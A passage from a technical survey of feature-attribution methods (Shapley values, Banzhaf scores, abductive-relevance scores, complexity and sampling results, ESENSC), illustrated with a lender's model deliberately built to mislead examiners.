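The bracket is zero whenever the addresses match, so no real applicant's score changes. For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), both baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are still (1, 0, 0), however large c is. Changing the credit-file address now raises or lowers the score by c on every row, but these effects cancel in the attribution. An examiner who found that a lender's attributions exactly matched an honest model's would learn nothing about c.

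Li and colleagues respond by giving up linearity. They approximate the value of each coalition by a constant b plus one number for each player present, and use those numbers as the attributions. The approximation minimises either the sum of the absolute errors raised to a power p above 1, or the largest absolute error. Setting p = 2 gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contributions with equal weight on every coalition. With three or more players, this is the only linear method in the family. The methods also give up completeness, but they keep symmetry and a condition that implies the dummy axiom.

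In tests on tree models from 12 datasets, a nonlinear method had the best average ranking score on ten, but no single method was best on all of them. The lead was large on some datasets and negligible on others, such as 3.38 against 3.37 on credit data. Nonlinear methods also fail to distinguish some models, as must any rule that reduces the eight values of a three-player game to three attributions. In the paper's appendix, the version that minimises the largest error gives the attributions (2, 1, 1) to a range of different three-player games.

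None of them helps with the majority model. When we compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 0, 0), its coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 have values 0, 0, 1 and 1. For every p, the best approximation starts at −¼ and rises by ½ per feature, so it is off by ¼ on every coalition. The savings account's attribution is therefore ½, compared with 1/3 under Shapley's rule, but this is still a third of the total. The game already includes the outputs on impossible rows, so dividing it differently can't remove them.

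### Attribution from simpler functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think that the usual axioms constrain attributions too much. For a model that depends on one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom determine every attribution. With linearity as well, each feature's attribution in a smooth model is the model's slope in that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder due to the model's curvature. They keep only linearity and add a continuity condition, which requires that if a sequence of models converges uniformly to a model f, their attributions converge to those of f.

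The construction starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Weighted sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model if the boxes are small, as bars approximate a curve. Once someone decides how to divide credit for each box, linearity and continuity determine the attributions for the whole model. In the simplest version, with two features between 0 and 1, feature 1 gets credit for a box only if the applicant's x1 is within the box's range for that feature. The credit equals the length of the box's side along feature 2. Adding up the weighted credits makes feature 1's attribution the average of the model f when x1 keeps its value and x2 varies from 0 to 1.

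This version violates the dummy axiom. If f = x1, the unused feature x2 receives ½, the average of x1, for every applicant. If we extend this version to the lender's three features and apply the earlier formulas to values between 0 and 1, the approved applicant's attributions are (1, ½, ½) under the honest model and (¾, ¾, ¾) under the hostile one, so the savings account gets credit under both.

In general, any linear attribution that meets the continuity condition is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The weights can be positive or negative, and they depend on the applicant and the feature but not on the model. Interventional Shapley values have this form, but Integrated Gradients generally doesn't, because it depends on the model's slopes, which can differ greatly between two models with nearly equal outputs.

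For methods of this form, the weights show what a hostile maker can exploit. Models that agree on the data are guaranteed equal attributions only if every input outside the data has zero weight. The dummy axiom holds only if feature j's weights sum to zero along each line on which only that feature varies. A method can meet both conditions for the savings account, because changing it leads from one real row to another, and the method then gives it zero attribution in the hostile model. For the address on the form, each such line contains only one real row, because changing one address without the other produces an impossible row. That row's weight must then be zero. A linear method that met both conditions would therefore give each address zero attribution for every applicant, even though the address decides every loan.

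## 2023 to 2025: requiring zero credit exactly for logically irrelevant features

The dummy axiom guarantees zero credit only to a feature that never affects the model's output, and completeness makes it impossible to extend that guarantee to every feature that has no local effect. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued for an intermediate condition, based on whether a feature helps to guarantee the output for a particular applicant. They found that Shapley values often violate this condition, and then proposed value functions under which a feature's score is zero exactly when it plays no part in any such guarantee.

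### Features that guarantee an output

A set of features is sufficient for an applicant's output if fixing those features at her values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any one of its features. An applicant may have several, of different sizes. A feature is *relevant* for her if it belongs to at least one of them, and *irrelevant* otherwise. For models that output numbers, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a chosen tolerance δ.

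One example is a model that approves anyone with x1 = 1 or x2 = 1. For the applicant (1, 0), fixing x1 at 1 guarantees approval, but fixing x2 at 0 leaves the output dependent on x1. The only abductive explanation is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant for this applicant.

Relevance can also be defined by what changes an output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that, for features with discrete values, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output. Here changing x1 is enough, so no minimal set includes x2. A refused applicant could therefore ignore every irrelevant feature when planning how to get the decision reversed.

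A feature that is inert everywhere is irrelevant for every applicant. But a feature can be irrelevant for one applicant and still matter for others. For example, x2 is irrelevant for (1, 0) but determines the outcome for anyone with x1 = 0. Relevance also avoids the conflict with completeness that Taimeskhanov and Garreau found. In their example, x1 was locally inert because it lay far above the threshold of zero, but fixing it at that value guarantees the output, so it is relevant and can receive the credit.

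### Where Shapley values disagree

If all four inputs to the model "x1 or x2" are equally likely, its average output is 3/4. Fixing x1 at 1 raises the average to 1, fixing x2 at 0 lowers it to 1/2, and fixing both gives 1. The Shapley values are therefore

- x1: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8
- x2: ½ × (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/8.

The irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. The conditional and interventional rules agree on these numbers because the features are independent.

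The dispute began with Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which compared scores with relevance for small yes/no models. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features, at all sixteen inputs. They ranked features by the absolute values of their scores:

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such input |
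|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

The problem is less common at individual inputs than the count of affected functions suggests. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of all function-input pairs and outranks every other feature in fewer than 0.2%.

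Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest score. Their four-feature example outputs 1 when x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing the first three features guarantees that output whatever x4 is, and any set of features that guarantees it must include all three, so x4 is irrelevant. Yet x4 scores about 0.17, while the three relevant features score about −0.12 each.

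They also prove that for any odd number of features, three or more, a relevant feature can have a score of zero. Suppose a model outputs x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1. At (1, 1, 1), x2 and x3 together guarantee the output of 1, though neither does so alone, so both are relevant. The Shapley values are (1/8, 3/8, 0). Fixing x3 lowers the average output by 1/4 if we have already fixed only x1, and raises it by 1/4 if we have already fixed only x2, so its contributions cancel.

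Models that other people had built for real tasks show similar problems. In a published decision tree for diagnosing a disease, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible patients. The same happened for 17% of possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five models that Huang and Marques-Silva built from public datasets, the rate was between 11.5% and 33.3%. All these scores were calculated as if every combination of values were equally likely, including symptoms that never occur together, so the rates could be higher or lower under a realistic distribution.

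*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the problem is not limited to models with yes/no outputs. Its example model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, where α is any nonzero number. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output. The average output is 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1 + α with x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore ½α − ½α = 0, while x2 receives α, which can be as large as we like.

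Létoffé and colleagues then construct a continuous model of two features between 0 and 2 that has the same four averages. The model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its steepness has a fixed limit. Researchers often impose such limits to make models resistant to small changes in their inputs. The disagreement remains, but the limit restricts its size, because the steepest slope in x1 is 1 + 28α when α is positive. They also sketch how to smooth out the model's kinks with polynomials, so the problem doesn't depend on the kinks either.

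### Evidence and guarantees

None of these examples breaks the dummy axiom. In the model "x1 or x2", x2 affects the output whenever x1 is 0, so it isn't inert everywhere and no axiom requires its score to be zero. The score of −1/8 also has a sensible reading, in which x2 counted against the applicant but x1 outweighed it. If we didn't yet know x1, learning that x2 is 0 would make approval less likely.

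The diagnostic tree contains a case of the same kind. Petechiae (small red spots under the skin) alone guarantee one of its two diagnoses. One patient without them received that diagnosis anyway because of his other features. The absence of petechiae was irrelevant for him, but its score of −0.14 was about three times the size of the scores of two relevant features, 0.045 each. A doctor could fairly take the negative score to mean that the tree had set aside evidence against the diagnosis.

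Marques-Silva and Huang reject readings based on the sign of a feature's score, arguing that an irrelevant feature has no role in producing or changing the output, whatever the sign of its score. In 55% of the four-feature functions, there is an input at which an irrelevant feature and a relevant one have scores with the same sign. They also argue that supporters of Shapley values should stand by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko's 2010 claim that a feature with no influence on a prediction receives a contribution of zero.

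The cases with matching signs show that a score's sign doesn't determine whether a feature is relevant, but the scores are still reasonable as measures of evidence. Suppose a lender approves applicants with x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 equal to 1. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 1), x1 alone guarantees refusal, so x2 is irrelevant. Yet x1 and x2 both have negative scores, because learning that x2 is 0 lowers the average output from 3/8 to 1/4, making refusal more likely when x1 is unknown.

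Under Shapley's dummy axiom, a feature has "no influence on the prediction" if it never changes the average output, whatever else we know. A reader of a denial letter would probably take the phrase to mean that the output for this applicant doesn't depend on the feature, so relevance seems the better standard for such letters. The applicant (0, 0, 1) would have been refused with either value of x2, so telling her that x2 was a reason would be misleading.

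### Scoring guarantees instead of averages

Marques-Silva and Huang first concluded that the use of Shapley values for explanation was fundamentally flawed. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function. Their main replacement is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the applicant's output, and 0 otherwise.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) explains that a feature gets credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 0), v is 1 for {x1} and {x1, x2}, and 0 for the empty set and {x2}. The corrected scores are therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

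Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure power in committees. In feature attribution, features take the place of voters, and a coalition wins if it guarantees the model's output. A feature's score is the share of all orders in which features can be added where adding that feature turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Such a score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and none can cancel another. If feature i belongs to an abductive explanation, it contributes 1 when added to the rest of that explanation, so its score is positive. Conversely, if adding i to a set contributes 1, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation, which must include i because the set was insufficient without it.

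Létoffé and colleagues also consider a value function that is 1 if changing only the features in S can alter the output, and prove that it gives the same scores. They also ran the SHAP tool with v(S) defined as the share of matching inputs that have the applicant's output. On six small decision trees, this version never ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, while the ordinary version had done so for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, out of 16 or 24. But this definition offers no guarantee, because when a yes/no model outputs 1, the share equals the average output, so "x1 or x2" still gets (3/8, −1/8).

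The main replacement keeps some of the usual axioms and changes others:

| Axiom | Corrected scores |
|---|---|
| Completeness | They add up to 1, whatever the size of the output. |
| Dummy | It holds, and zero now extends to every irrelevant feature. |
| Symmetry | It holds. |
| Linearity | It holds for sums of value functions, but not for sums of models. |
| Implementation invariance | It holds. |

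The scores stay the same if we relabel the outputs, as long as no other output becomes equal to the applicant's. They also work for outputs that aren't numbers, such as the names of diseases, whereas an average would require someone to number the diseases first.

Ignoring the size of the outputs can give equal scores to features with very different effects. For f = 100x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with two yes/no features and δ = 0, only both features together guarantee the output of 101. Each therefore scores ½, as under the equal split that linearity was meant to exclude. If we raise δ to 1, x1 alone becomes sufficient and the scores become (1, 0). A lender that chooses δ can thus decide whether x2 appears in the explanation. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

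Without cancellation, though, the corrected scores can detect behaviour that Shapley values miss. As shown earlier, adding c × (x1 + x3 − 2x1x3) to the lender's honest model leaves its attributions for (1, 1, 1) at (1, 0, 0), however large c is. With c = 2, fixing x1 no longer guarantees an output of 1, because the output is 3 if x3 = 0. Both x1 and x3 must be fixed to guarantee it, so the corrected scores change to (½, 0, ½).

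### The majority example and its constraint

The definition of sufficiency lets the remaining features take any value, including values that no applicant could have. In the lender's hostile model, any two favourable answers guarantee approval for the applicant (1, 1, 1). All three pairs of features are therefore abductive explanations, so the savings account x2 is relevant. Each feature scores one third, as under baseline Shapley values.

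The result changes if the examiner knows that the two addresses, x1 and x3, always agree. Then x1 = 1 implies x3 = 1, and those two votes decide the majority. Fixing either address guarantees approval, while fixing the savings account doesn't:

| Applicant | Hostile model, all inputs | Hostile model, only inputs with x1 = x3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
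| (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |

Over all inputs, the savings account gets credit only when its value matches the decision, as it does for the refused applicant (0, 0, 0). One minimal set of changes that would make the hostile model approve her is to open an account and change the address on the form but not in the credit file. The clerks would send that application back.

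*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives a simple way to build in a known constraint. If κ is the constraint and φ is the condition for the decision, the analyst looks for explanations of "if κ, then φ". Any input that breaks κ makes this statement true automatically, so the model's behaviour on such inputs can't invalidate a guarantee.

The constraint also reintroduces the conflict with the dummy axiom. Over all inputs, the honest model's scores are (1, 0, 0), but with x1 = x3 imposed they become (½, 0, ½), which gives credit to an address field that the model never uses. More copies of the address would divide the credit further, as under the conditional rule. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds that ignoring dependencies between features can produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant.

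If the examiner doesn't know the constraint, a hostile maker can distort the scores by changing very few outputs. Suppose the honest model has fifty yes/no features, and the applicant's values are all 1. The maker changes the output from 1 to 0 on a single impossible row, in which x2 and x3 are 0 and everything else is 1. Fixing x1 no longer guarantees approval, but fixing it together with x2 or x3 does. The corrected scores for x1, x2 and x3 become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Changing one row out of a million billion has given the savings account a sixth of the credit. With Shapley values based on average outputs, and all inputs equally likely, the same change would give it only about 0.0004.

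Another option is to use real records instead of a list of constraints. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can be easy to compute for every model. A tool called nuSHAP therefore checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs. The sample can be the model's training data, according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). If the lender's training data contain all four possible rows, nuSHAP's method gives the savings account a score of zero without anyone stating that x1 = x3.

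Their experiments don't test that advantage. To compare the two tools fairly, they gave nuSHAP the inputs that SHAP had sampled, which can include impossible rows. The average similarity between the two tools' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation in these results, which is true of the digits but not of the flowers. The comparison shows only that the rankings differ, so deciding which one is better depends on the argument for relevance.

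Checking guarantees against real records also has the same weakness as the conditional rule when values are unique. Each application number appears in only one record, so no other record can be a counterexample, and the number counts as sufficient by itself. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the two addresses and the application number then score one third each, even under the honest model.

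## 2021 to 2026: what the axioms cost to compute

Shapley's formula has one term for every coalition that a feature could join. The lender's three features form only eight coalitions, so anyone can work out the attributions by hand. But each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so a model with two hundred features has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to evaluate.

Baseline values sometimes take less computation, because a feature with the same value in the applicant and the baseline receives zero and can be left out. If the two rows differ in twenty features, about a million runs of the model give the exact attributions. If they differ in a hundred, computing them exactly requires a shortcut that exploits the model's structure. Whether one exists depends on the type of model and on the value function.

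### Two kinds of hard problem

Computer scientists call a method fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Doubling the number of features might then multiply the work by eight or sixteen, whereas it squares the work for a method that goes through every coalition.

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether any input makes a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with yes/no inputs output 1. Running the circuit once confirms that a given input works, but nobody has a fast method of finding such an input in every circuit that has one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for satisfiability. It is #P-hard (read "sharp P") if a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the inputs that make a circuit output 1. Counting these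 inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does. Most researchers believe that neither problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it. Both labels describe the worst case, and many individual models are easier.

### A Shapley value that answers a satisfiability question

Take any circuit C with inputs x1, …, xn, add one more input y, and let the model be

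f = C(x1, …, xn) and y.

If an applicant's values are all 1 and the baseline's values are all 0, the composite row for a coalition S has a 1 for each feature in S and a 0 for every other feature. Every possible input is therefore the composite row of some coalition.

The model "C and y" outputs 0 for a coalition without y, and otherwise outputs whatever C returns on that coalition's row. Adding y to a coalition therefore changes the output by 0 or 1, so no contribution of y can cancel another. Shapley's formula gives each contribution a positive weight, so the baseline Shapley value of y is positive exactly when some input makes C output 1. A fast method for computing that value, or even for telling whether it is positive, would also solve satisfiability quickly. Computing baseline Shapley values is therefore NP-hard for every type of model that can express "C and y", including neural networks.

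Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, use this construction for groups of decision trees that decide by majority vote. They start from m clauses, such as "x1 or x4 or not x7", which must all hold at once. For each clause, they build a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and y is 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always output 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the vote is 1 only if every clause holds and y is 1.

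### Proving that a feature does nothing

The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature that never affects the model's output, but no known method can quickly identify such features in general. In the model "C and y", where C is a Boolean formula that doesn't contain y, y has no effect exactly when no input satisfies C, so checking whether the axiom applies to a feature is as hard as satisfiability.

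It is easier to prove that a feature is active than that it is inert. If a lender admits that its model uses y, it can show the examiner two rows that differ only in y but get different outputs, and she can confirm this by running the model on both. Nobody has found an equally short type of proof that works for every inert feature.

The difficulty already appears in very simple models. Suppose that four players have 1, 2, 4 and 6 votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. With a quota of 6, the player with 1 vote never changes the result and is called a dummy. The others' total is always even, so it is never exactly 5. With a quota of 7, the same player can turn a total of 6 into a win. Marzouk and colleagues cite a proof that recognising dummies is coNP-complete, which here means as hard as proving that a circuit can't be satisfied. They then build neural networks that imitate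 these games. The difficulty comes from vote counts with many digits. If the counts are small whole numbers, an examiner can go through the possible totals.

Decision trees are easier to check. A feature affects a tree's output exactly when two leaves with different outputs have compatible conditions on all the other features, so the examiner only has to compare pairs of leaves. She can also quickly check whether a feature is inert on the records she holds by looking for applicants who differ only in that feature, though with two hundred features she may not find any.

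### Where shortcuts exist

Two groups worked out the main cases at about the same time. One of them, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

One direction of the proof uses only completeness. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. If all inputs are equally likely, the average gives the number of inputs that produce a 1. In the lender's hostile model, each feature gets an attribution of 1/6 under independent draws, so the average output is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2 and the model approves four of the eight rows. Computing the attributions is therefore #P-hard for any model whose approving inputs are hard to count. Because the argument uses only the total, even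 an equal split among all features would be just as hard to compute.

The other direction is to compute the Shapley values from averages. Suppose the applicant's values are all 1, and feature j is 1 with probability pj. Replace pj with (pj + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. This is equivalent to giving each feature the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise drawing it as before. The model's new average is therefore an average of v(S) over random coalitions, and z determines how large they tend to be. Repeating this for several values of z gives enough equations to find the total of v(S) for each coalition size. Doing so with feature i fixed at 1 and then at 0 gives its Shapley value from about 2d averages instead of 2^d coalition values.

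Under this result, attributions are easy to compute for decision trees and linear models. They are #P-hard to compute for the probability from logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. A lender can avoid this problem by explaining the weighted sum instead, because it is a linear model.

Trees are easy because of linearity. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf is a simple game. Suppose that only the applicant meets a leaf's conditions on a features, and only the baseline meets its conditions on b others. A composite row reaches the leaf when it has the applicant's values for all a features and the baseline's for all b. If the leaf outputs 1, each of the a features receives (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! and each of the b features loses a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)!. If neither row meets one of the conditions, the leaf contributes nothing. The hostile majority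 model is a tree with three approving leaves, and for the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0) they give the familiar thirds:

| Approving leaf | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Linearity also applies to a model that sums the outputs of many trees. The shortcut fails for a majority vote because a vote isn't a sum, and the construction with clauses shows that another shortcut is unlikely to exist.

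*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extended the polynomial-time result from trees to a large family of circuits, again with independent features. In these circuits, the parts joined by an "and" gate must not share features, and the parts joined by an "or" gate must never be true together. If either condition is dropped, the problem is #P-hard.

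Arenas and colleagues' negative results matter for denial letters. A lender's policy may be made of simple rules, such as approving anyone who has savings and a steady job, or a house and a guarantor. A fast randomised method can estimate how many inputs such a policy approves, to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove, under widely believed assumptions, that no such method exists for the Shapley values, even if each rule has at most two conditions and a favourable answer never counts against anyone. They also prove, under such assumptions, that no fast method can reliably tell which of two features has the larger value, which a lender needs to know to put its reasons in order.

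### Why matching costs more than overwriting

Marzouk and colleagues compared the three value functions across several types of model. The table gives their results when the data come from a hidden Markov model, which generates features in sequence from an unseen state that changes at each step. Independent features and finite sets of records are special cases of a hidden Markov model.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
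|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, decision tree, or sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Vote among trees | NP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Network with sigmoid units | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Recurrent network with ReLU units | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the first row, conditional values can be computed in polynomial time if the features are independent, but then they equal the interventional values. If the distribution is simply the lender's past records, Marzouk and colleagues list the computation as NP-hard, and Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved it #P-hard. Because of this hardness, nobody can correct the fast method that SHAP's creators published for decision trees so that it gives exact conditional values in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

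Interventional values are easier to compute than conditional ones because an interventional v(S) averages over the same past applicants for every S. An analyst can therefore compute baseline values against each past applicant separately and then average them. A conditional v(S) divides by the number of applicants who match on S, which changes with S, so the calculation doesn't split into one small problem per past applicant. ManifoldShap also divides by an amount that depends on S, so it can't use this shortcut either. Joint Baseline Shapley doesn't divide, but it multiplies the model by a density, and if a neural network estimates the density, the product is no longer a tree.

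The corrected scores, which give zero to irrelevant features and only to those, are even harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for the circuits where Arenas and colleagues had found a fast method for ordinary Shapley values. The corrected scores take polynomial time to compute if the model is given as a table of all its inputs and outputs, but the table doubles in length with each added yes/no feature.

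For tree models, the attributions that take little compute are the ones that evaluate the model on rows of data that could not occur. A lender therefore has a practical reason to use these attributions even if it has nothing to hide.

### What sampling preserves

Most tools estimate these values. The most direct way is to average what each feature adds over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound for averages guarantees that about 74,000 orders are enough to estimate one feature's value to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many features there are. This is consistent with the result of Arenas and colleagues, which is about percentage error. An error of 0.01 is about 3% of a value of 0.3, but 100 times a value of 0.0001.

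KernelSHAP, another common tool, draws random coalitions and fits a regression. It approximates v(S) by a constant plus one number for each feature present, giving more weight to very small and very large coalitions. If the regression included every coalition, the fitted numbers would be the exact Shapley values. With a limited sample, the two approaches preserve different axioms:

| Axiom | Random orders | Regression on random coalitions |
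|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Exact | Exact, if the fit must match v(∅) and v(N) |
| Dummy | Exact | Approximate |
| Symmetry | Approximate | Approximate |
| Linearity | Exact, with the same orders for each model | Exact, with the same coalitions for each model |

The attributions from each order satisfy completeness and the dummy axiom, so their average over any sample of orders does too. For interventional values, the analyst must also use the same past applicants before and after each switch, because otherwise random differences between applicants could give credit to a dummy feature.

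When orders are sampled at random, symmetry holds only on average. In the majority model, the feature that comes second in an order gets all the credit, so a single order gives the savings account all of it or none. The exact value is 1/3, and an estimate from ten orders has a standard error of about 0.15. The three features should tie, but their ranking in a denial letter would often depend on the random draw.

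Regression can fail the dummy axiom badly. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if x1 and x2 are both 1 and ignores x3. For (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the exact values are (½, ½, 0). If the sample contains only the coalitions {x1} and {x2}, both have value 0, so the fit gives x1 and x2 zero attribution and completeness forces the entire output of 1 onto x3. Sampling each coalition together with its complement corrects this example, but not every case. If the model requires x1, x2 and x3 and ignores x4, sampling each of the first three features alone, along with the complements, gives x4 an attribution of −½. These errors disappear as the sample grows, but an examiner can't tell from a small KernelSHAP attribution whether the model uses the feature.

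In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that many estimators built from randomly drawn coalitions have the same main source of error. Each estimator explicitly or implicitly approximates v by a simpler function h whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then uses the sample to correct for the difference. The mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, and also depends on how well h fits v and how the coalitions are chosen. Liu and colleagues use a first batch of samples to choose h and the sampling method, and get smaller errors than existing estimators for the same number of model runs.

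### A dependence too rare to sample

Better estimators don't help to find a dependence that almost no coalition reveals. Let the model have forty inputs besides y, and let C output 1 only when one particular set of twenty inputs is 1 and the other twenty are 0. For the applicant with all ones and the baseline with all zeros, y contributes only if it arrives immediately after exactly those twenty. Its exact Shapley value is

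20! × 20! / 41! ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹³.

A random order reveals this contribution with the same tiny probability. A computer that tried a million orders a second would need about 65 days on average. KernelSHAP would have to draw the one coalition with a nonzero value, which happens about once in 24 trillion draws. Until then, both methods sample only zeros and attribute zero to y. A fitted h doesn't help, because the sample gives no evidence that v is ever nonzero.

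The estimates are off by less than a trillionth, which is extremely accurate by the usual standard, but the exact value is also too small to notice.

The dependence is easy to see in the explanation of an applicant it affects. Suppose the applicant has 1 for y and for the twenty triggering inputs, and 0 for the rest. Only those twenty-one features differ from the baseline, and the output is 1 only when all of them are present, so each receives an attribution of 1/21. An examiner would miss the trigger by explaining a sample of typical applicants but would find it by explaining the cases with surprising outcomes.

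### The price of respecting the data

Methods that avoid impossible rows need extra computation. Yeh and colleagues timed several on photographs from fifty classes, using one graphics processor. Training the classifier that estimates the density for Joint Baseline Shapley took 74 seconds, while training the model that predicts conditional averages took 2,976 seconds. The latter takes longer because it has to learn the right output for every partly hidden picture, while the classifier only has to tell real pictures from altered ones.

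Training happens only once, however, and each explanation took about 1,800 seconds with any of the methods they ran, even with only ten random orders. The 48 minutes they saved on training is less time than two explanations take. Running time matters more for conditional values estimated by sampling, which need 10 to 100 model runs per coalition, while most other methods need one. At that rate, half an hour per picture would become 5 to 50 hours, and Yeh and colleagues left this version out of their test on photographs.

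Taufiq and colleagues point out that ManifoldShap needs only a trained classifier, so it should also take little computation to set up. But the number of composite rows it discards can grow quickly. Suppose a lender's data contain ten independent pairs of yes/no fields, where the two fields in a pair always agree and yes and no are equally likely. If a coalition contains one field from each pair, filling in the other ten from a past applicant produces a realistic row only when all ten match, which happens once in 1,024 cases. With twenty pairs it happens about once in a million, so the lender's records might contain no usable row except the applicant's own. The conditional rule has the same shortage of matches.

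### ESENSC: fewer coalitions, different axioms

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, avoid both sampling and the full sum by changing the axioms. Their rule uses only 2d + 2 coalitions: the empty one, the full one, those with a single feature, and those that lack a single feature. For two hundred features, that makes 402. The rule first gives each feature the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last:

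bj = ½ [ v({j}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(N) − v(N without j) ].

If both brackets are zero, the feature receives zero. The remaining features keep their bj and share equally whatever is needed to make the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). For any number of features other than three, Hiraki and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Efficiency and the dummy axiom**, as for Shapley values.
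- **Pairwise interaction splitting.** If features interact only in pairs, each pair shares its joint effect equally.
- **Restricted differential marginality.** Suppose two games give the same difference between what feature i adds and what feature j adds to every coalition without them. Then the difference between their attributions must also be the same, provided that neither feature has two zero brackets and that the same features have them in both games.
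- **Information parsimony.** The attributions may depend on the values of at most 2d + 2 coalitions.

Only Shapley values satisfy efficiency, the dummy axiom and the marginality axiom without its provisos. The unrestricted marginality axiom follows from symmetry and linearity. ESENSC keeps symmetry but replaces linearity with the restricted version and the limit on information.

In tests on house prices and credit records, using neural networks and tree ensembles, the rule's attributions were close to the exact Shapley values, and generally closer than those of the usual sampling tools. But the researchers could compute exact values only for up to 16 features, and many of the features they added to the housing data were random noise. The tests also didn't include any models built to mislead.

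ESENSC is undefined for the lender's hostile model. With the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the applicant (1, 1, 1), no feature changes the majority when it is added first or last. Every bracket is therefore zero, and no feature is left to receive the credit. This can also happen with realistic inputs, such as when a lender approves anyone with at least two of four good marks. Hiraki and colleagues exclude such games and prove that, with four or more features, no rule could satisfy all five axioms if these games were included.

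With interventional values, ESENSC gives the hostile model attributions of (¼, 0, ¼), with zero for the savings account. This is correct for real applicants, but fragile. If the maker adds a millionth of a point to the score of everyone with a savings account, no decision changes, but the feature's brackets are no longer zero. The feature then receives an equal share of the remainder, and the attributions jump to about (5/24, 2/24, 5/24). Linearity would have prevented the jump, because it requires the effect of an addition to the model to be proportional to its size.

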